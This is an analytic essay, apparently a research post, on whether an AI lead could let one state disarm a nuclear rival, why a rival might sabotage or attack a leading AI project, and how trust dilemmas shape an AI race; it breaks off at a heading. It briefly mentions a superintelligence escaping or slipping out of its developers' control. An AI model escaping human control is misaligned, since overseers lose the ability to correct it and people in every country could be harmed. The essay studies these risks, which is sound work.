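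*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a lead in AI could then afford systems that are now far too expensive, and build them faster than its rival could build countermeasures. The argument depends on cheap factories and large numbers of ordinary sensors and interceptors, and does not require superintelligence or a new kind of weapon.

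Pimpale describes in detail a scenario in which the attacker strikes in peacetime, without warning. In peacetime, most of the defender's weapons are at known locations, such as silos, ports and airfields. Russia and China keep even their truck-mounted missiles in garrison, so the attacker has to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast, or from orbit, could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. The attacker then has to shoot down any surviving missiles that the defender launches. The United States now has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Pimpale envisages thousands of cheap ones on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

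Pimpale estimates that all this would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient lead in AI. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so make a leader more willing to consider the attack. He assesses whether such a strike is technically feasible and does not address whether any government would order one.

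### Why it would be so difficult

A submarine at sea is very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly every other electromagnetic signal, so navies have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally bumped into each other. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, from magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and from satellites that pick up wakes on the surface. But a hunter would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every boat at once, while the owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another twenty years.

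Cold War history partly supports both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A navy can therefore fall behind in hiding its submarines without realising how far. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

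The trucks that carry missiles are easier targets, because AI is good at picking out a familiar shape from a mass of satellite images. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker must also track every truck across a large country at the same time, send the positions to its weapons, and strike before the trucks drive away. B can respond with cheap measures, such as netting over roads and dummy vehicles, that don't require AI as good as A's.

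Horowitz also doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. They would have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but they are small, have little power, and cannot easily communicate under water. Watching even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. He admits that empirical evidence cannot yet settle the matter. He also deliberately sets AGI aside, so his article is a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

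Missile defence may be the hardest part. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, notes that an American system would have less than thirty minutes to deal with missiles moving at up to twenty times the speed of sound. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. An attacker can release decoys that look like warheads on radar and cost much less than the interceptors wasted on them. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need good data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy has a strong incentive to falsify its missile tests. A country facing a perfect missile defence could still use a nuclear torpedo or smuggle in a bomb.

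Not all of these objections apply to Pimpale's scenario. Horowitz argues that mobile launchers would be hard to hit, but he sets aside a true "bolt-from-the-blue" attack, which is what Pimpale proposes. If B's trucks are parked in their garrisons, their ability to hide on the road does not protect them. The success of A's attack therefore depends heavily on whether A could build what it needs without B noticing and sending its trucks and submarines out.

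A could probably hide part of it. As Winter-Levy says, an AI that finds new patterns in satellite pictures A already has would leave no visible trace. But A cannot hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, around ten times as many objects as in SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network today. Pimpale suggests that A could pass off orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space. This might fool B for a while, but a nervous government that saw its main rival launch tens of thousands of unexplained satellites would not wait for proof that they were weapons before putting more submarines to sea.

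A also cannot rehearse the attack, as Fearon pointed out, and a simulation is only as accurate as A's knowledge of B's secrets. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to risk the country on the belief that the system had correctly identified every decoy.

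A superintelligence might invent a method that nobody has thought of, and the two analysts concede that very rapid progress "could really change the calculus". But IAPS expects that an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a state's missiles. The state can keep the computers that control them off every outside network, so an AI may have nothing to hack into remotely. An AI might instead send swarms of tiny drones to jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions, but IAPS thinks this speculative approach would be unlikely to work everywhere, and that dozens of warheads might survive.

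### An illustration: 600 warheads, 30 survivors

Suppose that B has 600 warheads and that A's surprise attack destroys 95% of them. Even such a successful attack would leave B with 30. Suppose also that A's leaders will attack only if they have at least a 90% chance of stopping all 30. If the defence stops each warhead with probability *r*, independently of the others, it stops all of them with probability *r*^30. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives the minimum *r* as 0.9^(1/30), or about 99.65%, which means the defence could miss only about one warhead in 285 on average.

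These figures are illustrative, but 600 is close to the size of China's arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, so the current number is probably somewhat higher than 600. If B had 1,000 warheads and the same attack left 50, the defence would have to stop each one with 99.79% reliability.

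| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 30 gets through | Chance that none of 6 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 53% |
| 95% | 21% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.65% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

In the last column, the attack destroys 99% of B's warheads and leaves only six. A mediocre defence is much more useful against so few, so better sensors and better interceptors are more dangerous together than either would be alone.

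Firing several interceptors at each warhead could achieve the required reliability. If one interceptor hits 55% of the time, eight fired at the same warhead will all miss only about 0.17% of the time. Defending against 30 warheads this way would take 240 interceptors, which is more than five times what the United States has but not an impossible number. If each warhead travels with ten convincing decoys, however, A has to shoot at 330 objects and needs 2,640 interceptors, all within range at the right moment. More cheap interceptors could solve that problem too, which is the strongest point in favour of the manufacturing argument.

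Cheap interceptors help much less against a fault they all share. The calculation treats the eight shots as independent, but they might all miss for the same reason, such as the software mistaking the warhead for a decoy. If there is a 5% chance of an error that lets any warhead through, A's chance of stopping everything cannot exceed 95%, however many interceptors it buys. If the chance of such an error is 11%, A cannot reach 90%. A would also have to estimate the chance of such an error without ever having faced B's real missiles.

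The 90% standard is a choice, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about it among nuclear strategists. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a defence stopped 95% of the 30 warheads, A could expect one or two to get through. Most leaders would find that intolerable, but a leader who already expected a nuclear war might not.

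### Whether the advantage would last

If A could disarm B safely, it could probably make its position last. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive strategic advantage could use threats or war to force every other country to end its AI programme, so that no rival could catch up by developing its own AI. They also doubt whether the winning state would remain stable, since a coup or civil war could end its supremacy or transfer it to someone else.

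The greater difficulty is that Pimpale's two to five years of preparation are much longer than any current lead. If B is seven months behind, it will match the AI A started with long before A has finished building, and can use that AI to design decoys, protect its communications or build interceptors of its own. A would have to extend its lead to years, or prepare so quickly that B had too little time to respond. Pimpale thinks A's better AI could keep it ahead of each countermeasure, but nearly everything would have to work on the same day, because B needs only a few warheads to survive.

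B could also prepare before it knows how large A's lead will be. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. Any other state with a nuclear arsenal and a reasonable budget could copy much of this approach. However, Winter-Levy warns that some preparations, such as dispersing launchers and letting junior officers order a launch, would make accidents more likely.

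### The weakest link

The argument is weakest in its claim that AI could let a state overcome nuclear retaliation. One state is already somewhat ahead in AI, there is some evidence that progress is accelerating, and a large lead would very likely bring some economic and military benefit. A leading state might even come to dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. But a decisive strategic advantage requires superiority over all rivals, and nobody has shown how a state could disarm a large nuclear power with enough confidence to act on it. The claim is weak mainly because it has to meet such a high standard, and it would remain weak even if AI considerably improved every part of the attack.

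The strongest reason to change this judgement would be a demonstration that one navy could follow another's missile submarines continuously for months while the other side was trying to hide them. Pruet and colleagues point to materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Researchers are using AI to search for such materials, but there has been no confirmed breakthrough so far. Tests in which interceptors reliably picked out real warheads among unfamiliar decoys would matter almost as much, especially if the price of an interceptor fell tenfold.

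The second link deserves watching too. If the gap between American and Chinese systems grew from months to years while the leading country's research kept accelerating, A might have time to build what Pimpale describes. Pruet and colleagues say that there are still very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, so a few careful studies could change the estimates substantially. Military findings would be much harder to get. A navy that had learned to track B's submarines would keep it secret, so B might be wrong about whether its deterrent still worked.

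## Why a rival might attack before the advantage exists

B's leaders have to decide what to do about A's AI before anyone knows how powerful it will be. If they wait for proof, A may already be too strong to stop. B might attack in this position even if it has read the evidence correctly, because some wars can start without either side making a mistake.

### How a shift in power can cause a war

Robert Powell explains such wars in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so if they know each other's strength and what each would lose by fighting, they should be able to find a deal that both prefer. Powell shows that a large, fast shift in power can prevent such a deal. The declining state would accept only a deal that requires the rising state to be generous later, when it will no longer have a reason to be, and the rising state cannot commit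 to that in advance. Patell and Guest, whose model adapts Powell's, cite his work as the classic example of bargaining that fails even when both sides have complete information.

In a simple example with invented numbers, A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and only the next two years matter. A war now would cost each side 20, and the winner would get the whole territory for both years. B has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to A. Peace would leave them 200 to share, and giving B 130 and A 70 would leave both better off than fighting. But A has only 100 to hand over this year, so it would have to promise B another 30 next year. By then B's chance of winning will have dropped to 10%, war will cost B more than it could expect to gain, and A will be able to keep everything. B foresees this and fights now, even though A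 has not lied and both sides know the odds.

A slower shift would make peace possible. If B's chance of winning dropped only to 60%, B could still demand 40 next year under threat of war, and 80 this year would make up the rest of its 120.

How far this applies to AI therefore depends partly on speed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. A and B would have time for many rounds of bargaining before the balance changed on Mueller's timetable, but might have time for only one summit on the faster one.

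### B's decision in numbers

In Powell's model, both states know how power will shift. In the model by Patell and Guest, B can only guess, and it does better by attacking once its chance of being dominated is greater than *c*/*V*, the loss from fighting now divided by the loss from domination.

Let *c* be 20 and *V* be 100, which makes the threshold 0.2. If A has a 0.5 chance of gaining the advantage and a 0.3 chance of then exploiting it, B expects to lose 15 by waiting. This is less than *c*, so B waits. If A's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 24, which is more than *c*, so B attacks. A could still prevent the war by persuading B that the chance of exploitation was below 0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 equals the threshold of 0.2.

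Attacks can also fail. If this one works only half the time, B loses 20 either way and still faces the original danger half the time. Its expected loss from attacking is 20 plus half of 24, or 32, compared with 24 from waiting. If the attack works with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*s* × *V*), which here is 0.4.

| Chance A gains the advantage | Chance A exploits it | Chance the attack works | B's expected loss from waiting | B's expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
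|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 100% | 15 | 20 | Wait |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 24 | 20 | Attack |
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 16 | 20 | Wait |
| 80% | 30% | 50% | 24 | 32 | Wait |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 48 | 44 | Attack |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones, but the formula shows which of B's beliefs matter and by how much. If B expected to lose 60 rather than 20 in a war with nuclear-armed A, the threshold for an attack with even odds of success would be 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, B would never attack, however frightened it was.

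The loss from waiting may also be smaller than 100. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave B's deterrent intact. If B put the loss from subnuclear dominance at 40, the threshold would be 0.5 even for an attack that was certain to work.

The same formula applies to smaller attacks. If B would lose only 2 by attempting sabotage with a 10% chance of working, the threshold is 0.2, the same as if B would lose 20 in a war that always works. Mueller makes a similar point in a footnote, writing that an attacker with little enough to lose has little reason not to try, even if the chance of success is tiny. So B might reject war but still try to sabotage A's project.

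The formula treats the choice as now or never, but if B could attack next year with the same losses and odds, it would usually do better to wait and learn more. An attack is more likely when B thinks its chance to act is about to disappear, perhaps because A is moving its computers somewhere safer or handing its research over to AI. A failed attack might also make A more hostile. If that raised the chance of exploitation from 0.3 to 0.6, B's loss from the attack in the fourth row would be 44 instead of 32.

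### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the ease of sabotage could keep the peace. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states disable any rival AI project that seems to be heading for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after being attacked. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers recognize it.

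B would start with espionage, reading the developers' messages and hacking their phones. It could then turn to covert sabotage. It might bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers might make chips fail more often, or subtly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If this did not work, B could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre depends on, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The most extreme steps would be wider hostilities and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

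The threat of attack is supposed to deter A because A would spend a fortune on a project that its rivals would never let it finish. Rivals might attack because A could use a superintelligence to threaten them, or lose control of a system that may then threaten everyone. Only one rival has to find either risk unacceptable for the threat to be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

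However, suppose the project costs A 30 and is worth 100 if completed. A will still go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 70%, or above 97% if the project is worth 1,000. A's fear of a wider war would lower both figures. Sabotage that works one time in ten may be worth trying for B, but it is far too unreliable to deter A. B is therefore likely to attempt a good deal of sabotage without deterring A much.

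### Objections and replies

Critics ask what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake, but AI research becomes dangerous gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, and from outside, a company that uses AI for most of its research looks much like one that uses AI for all of it. Even with Anthropic's own data, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up, and B's spies would probably know less.

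Hendrycks and colleagues admit that setting thresholds is a "wicked" problem with no clean technical solution. They want states to tell each other in advance which acts would provoke which response. They also think B could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it did not attack data centres that merely ran a chatbot. The inspectors might be AI systems, which could examine A's code and report only whether A was keeping to the rules. This would help, but Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to an explicit red line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. He adds that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out red-line threats in the past decade.

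A might also build its data centre underground to put it out of B's reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost as much as several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later would be even harder, and B could sabotage the site during construction. Insiders and hackers could still get in.

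This is a fairly good answer for buried projects but a weaker one for dispersed projects. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large and varied, with many duplicate parts, so a few small strikes would not cripple it. Destroying a data centre also leaves any copy of the model stored elsewhere intact. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave B with far too many targets. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for this possibility, and hope AI-assisted inspections would still work once development was less centralised.

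The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberweapons, so that states don't have to use missiles, and data centres far from cities, so that fewer people would die in a missile strike. But if data centres were remote, B would also have less to lose by attacking them. Mueller mentions that a state could do the opposite and put likely targets near civilians, so that a strike would seem more likely to escalate and threats of retaliation would be more credible.

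A's threat to hit back in kind may not deter B either. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might happily give up its own AI programme to take out its rival's more valuable one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. A would therefore have to threaten something worse than the loss of B's programme, and B might doubt that A would risk a major war over a damaged power station. The threat is even weaker if B expects nobody to trace the attack. Mueller takes some comfort that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much.

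Secrecy is another problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. But if A cannot distinguish sabotage from bad luck, it may never learn that B's threat is real, or it may blame B for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve if attacks go unnoticed.

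The best-known precedent cited for MAIM is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It shows that states can sabotage a well-guarded technical project from a distance. It is weaker evidence that sabotage deters, because Iran repaired the damage and continued enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to threaten the attackers with. MAIM seems more convincing as an explanation of why B would be tempted to interfere than as a reason to expect A to stop.

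### Why it may not come to war

Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published a sceptical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end of the range of opinion on how likely a preventive war is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

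In his own chapter, Mueller says that AI would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and they then decided that attacking was a good idea despite the risks. People who worry about AI and war usually focus on the motive, but rival states have always had plenty of motives, and wars between them are still rare, especially in the past 80 years. Great-power wars are the easiest to deter because they would so obviously be destructive. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well for disputes about AI, "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous".

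That exception is large, because it is exactly the belief that would push B over its threshold. Mueller knows that such a belief can be disastrous, and cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same way.

Chinese leaders might not expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage. They might think China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would then damage the research that China was hoping to exploit. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Either view would lower their estimate of the chance that the United States gains an advantage it can use, even if they didn't think it was benevolent.

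Rendall and colleagues add other reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Missiles might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computing that looks harmless. In the formula's terms, B's estimate of the danger is low, its attack may well fail, and the harm to B could be enormous.

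The history of nuclear programmes gives this view some support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no bomb yet and could not have retaliated against American cities, but the United States still held back, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons either. No state is known to have launched a preventive strike on the nuclear programme of a rival that already had the bomb.

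Rendall and colleagues do not think their doubts rule out an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba. They think a state might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The comparison is imperfect, since President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and a leader worried about AI might have only test scores and intercepted messages. Still, the argument that officials will dismiss superintelligence weakens as signs of it become easier to see.

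Taiwan increases the risk. A state that would never start a war over a data centre might be more willing to fight over an island that it already claims and that has chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A full-scale attack aimed only at A's AI programme seems unlikely for now. Limited sabotage is more likely, and so is a war that starts over another issue but is partly caused by fear of A's AI.

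A might also strike first. Mueller notes that a state with AGI could attack its competitors' programmes to preserve its lead, or their offensive weapons because it expected them to attack. B has to allow for this, and its precautions may look to A like preparations for war.

### Spying, cutting off supplies and racing

Espionage is probably the easiest of B's options short of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If B steals the weights of A's best model, it closes much of the gap without slowing A down. Good intelligence might also calm B if it showed that A was making less progress than B had feared. But A is likely to respond with more secrecy, which would leave B uncertain again and, as Rendall and colleagues warn, make it harder for the public to debate the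 dangers.

Both sides can restrict supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track every advanced AI chip, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. But one of their examples of smuggling is a buyer in Singapore who diverts chips to China, and American export controls also aim to slow China down. To B, such controls look like an attempt to extend A's lead. The United States has not applied its export controls consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

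B can retaliate by withholding materials that A needs. In 2025, during a trade dispute, China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Measures like these are much safer than missiles, but they can convince the other side that it has little time left to act. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

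B's remaining choice is to race. This may be the most dangerous response, even though B attacks nobody. Testing AI systems and making them safe takes time, and a government that fears domination will be tempted to skip some of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that frightened officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of their AI. By contrast, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million when faced with the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

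Racing can look sensible to B. In the earlier example, B faces a 24% chance of domination. Suppose B can halve this to 12% by neglecting safety, but doing so creates a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.) If the two risks are independent, B's chance of disaster falls from 24% to about 21%. But A can neglect safety too and win back its lead. B then faces the original 24% chance of domination and a 10% chance of loss of control in each country, for a total risk of about 38%. A is also worse off, because an AI that escaped in either country could harm both. Each might prefer to slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

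## Why a leading developer would need other states' trust

A is ahead, so it might seem to have little need of B's good opinion. But B's choice between waiting, racing and attacking depends on what it expects A to do later, and A has some influence over that. The argument that A should care about B's trust has five premises:

1. Rival governments think that the leading developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage.
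2. They cannot be sure how it would use one.
3. Until the advantage is complete, they can still harm or obstruct the leading developer.
4. The leading developer does better if they hold back.
5. Trust takes time to build, and is hardest to build once rivals can see power shifting.

If all this is true, trust that A builds early is worth more to it than trust would be in an ordinary rivalry.

Not every rival government currently believes that AI could make A dominant. If B never comes to believe it, A loses little by not having earned B's trust, but A cannot count on that. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state which races because it fears its rivals' superintelligence cannot also assume that those rivals have overlooked its importance. IAPS expects China to notice American progress in time to respond if the transition takes months or years, though a sudden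 algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise.

B also has to guess what A would do with its advantage, and some prominent Americans have given it reason to fear the worst. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that military superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States as the only superpower. Amodei was writing in defence of democracy, but officials in Moscow and Beijing tend to remember 1991 as a disaster.

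Katzke and Futerman think that if A relied on laboratory security instead of B's trust, it would only exchange one danger for another. If B's spies can still get in, B keeps up and A loses its lead. But keeping them out gives B more reason to attack while an attack can still work. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

A nearly always does better if B does not attack, since even a failed attack would do damage and might start a larger war. A also gains if B races less and so takes fewer risks with safety. But the gains rise unevenly with trust. If B would attack only when it put the chance of exploitation above 25%, lowering its estimate from 30% to 20% would prevent an attack, but a larger drop from 60% to 40% would not. A does not know B's threshold, so it cannot tell in advance how much a given amount of reassurance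 will achieve.

### What trust means

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than take advantage of one's own cooperation. State B can therefore trust state A without liking it. A may prefer cooperation because its leaders are decent, because war would ruin its economy, or because its voters would object to anything else. Trust also comes in degrees. B might put the chance that A prefers cooperation at 30% or at 90%, and how much confidence it needs depends on what it could lose.

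Suppose states A and B agree to keep their missiles away from a shared border. B trusts A if it thinks A would keep the deal even if A could get away with breaking it. If B thinks A would like to move its missiles forward but fears the response, B is relying on deterrence. If B sends inspectors to count the missiles, it is relying on verification. If B can neither punish nor inspect, has no good reason to think A likes the deal, and goes along anyway, it is hoping that A will comply.

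In practice governments mix these. Inspections can build trust, because each clean one is some evidence that A can be trusted. But an inspector can check only what A is doing now, and B mainly worries about what A will want once nobody can stop it.

Wheeler (2008) doubts that an account like Kydd's, in which states simply pursue their own interests, can explain trust. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that a purely self-interested actor will always exploit someone if it would gain by doing so. Real trust would then require a willingness to forgo a gain. This hardly matters in most disputes between states, where the costs of cheating are stable enough for B to rely on them. But a decisive strategic advantage would remove many of the costs that had kept A honest. Kydd's definition still works, but B has to consider what A would prefer both before and after gaining the advantage.

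### The trust dilemma

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects his partner to go after a hare should do the same, or he will go hungry. This situation is known as the stag hunt, the assurance game or the trust dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, treat it as the basic model of how two states that both want peace can end up in conflict.

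Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that they make racing a bad idea. If superintelligence could defeat every army, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. It would also have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of every competitor, so its makers would have little time to learn to control it, and an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy them. If they did keep control, a handful of people would be able to overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy rather than protect it.

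Their illustration uses invented payoffs. "Holding back" means not building superintelligence, which demands more of A than restraint does, since restraint would let A build it as long as A did not then threaten B's survival. Their table as printed does not match their text. If the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row, as is usual, each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and there is no dilemma. The numbers fit if the first one belongs to the player who chooses the column:

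| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. This game has two, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

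In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both sides race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both would prefer that neither raced. People who think an AI race is inevitable often have something like this in mind. A trust dilemma calls for a different remedy, because a state in one will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will too.

### How much confidence A needs

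Let *R* be A's payoff if both sides hold back, *T* its payoff if it races alone, *P* its payoff if both race, and *S* its payoff if it holds back and B races. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. A expects *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* from holding back and *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* from racing. Holding back is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

Here *P* − *S* is what A saves by racing if B races, and *R* − *T* is what A throws away by racing if B would have held back. The more A has to lose by being left behind, compared with what it would throw away, the surer of B it needs to be. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same condition the other way round. With payoffs of 1, *g*, 0 and −*l* in place of *R*, *T*, *P* and *S*, peace is possible only if each side puts the chance that the other is incurably hostile at no more than 1/(1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)).)

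| Case | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Confidence needed | Gain from mutual racing to mutual holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Racing alone is nearly as good as cooperation | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 6 |
| The state left behind is dominated | 10 | 8 | 4 | −40 | 0.96 | 6 |
| Mutual racing is also a disaster | 10 | 8 | −20 | −40 | 0.91 | 30 |
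| Racing alone is dangerous too | 10 | −10 | −20 | −40 | 0.50 | 30 |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, A should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one-in-nine chance that B will do the same. That threshold is surprisingly low because of the numbers they chose. Elsewhere they imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, with either outcome equally disastrous. They concede that the United States would then go ahead. It would hold back only if the chance of China building one fell to 10%, so it would need 90% confidence that China would hold back too. That is much closer to the confidence needed in the cases where one side could end up dominated.

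They also write that the required confidence falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing. This is only partly right. When *P* drops from 4 to −20, the gain from cooperation rises from 6 to 30, but the confidence A needs falls only from 0.96 to 0.91. A would badly want an agreement but still be very nervous about keeping its side of it. The required confidence falls much further when racing alone becomes less attractive. If A thinks it would probably lose control of its own superintelligence, or provoke an attack before finishing it, then *T* might be −10, and a confidence of 50% would be enough.

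Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends mainly on whether governments believe that a race would be dangerous even for the winner. If they do, they can achieve the trust each needs. A government that thinks advanced AI is easy to control and expects no attack will see much less reason to hold back.

Suppose A values racing alone at 12 and mutual cooperation at 10, with *P* at 4 and *S* at 0. A then does better by racing whether B holds back (12 rather than 10) or races (4 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the formula gives a required confidence of 2, which is impossible. A would race even if it were certain that B would not, so trust cannot help unless the payoffs change. If sanctions by other countries took 3 off A's gain from racing alone, *T* would fall to 9 and the game would become a trust dilemma again, with a required confidence of 0.8. But Katzke and Futerman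 doubt that any realistic commitment could change the order of the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

Katzke and Futerman put more weight on verification, which changes *q* but not the payoffs. They argue that inspections do not have to be perfect, because the confidence required in a trust dilemma is always below 100%. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is holding back, and that an inspection would miss a secret project one time in five. A clean inspection would raise A's confidence to about 88%. That would be enough if A needed 67%, but if A needed 96%, inspectors could miss no more than about one secret project in 16. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to spot, because at present it would need enormous data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

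A and B have to be able to trust each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if either side's distrust is too great, the only equilibrium is conflict. Even if everyone knows that A is peaceful, A will race if it distrusts B, and B will race because it can see that A is about to. Enough trust on both sides still doesn't guarantee peace, since mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the simple version of the game. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the two governments might only need to show each other that they are rational. That seems too optimistic, because a rational state still races if it expects the other to.

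### Why early trust may be worth more

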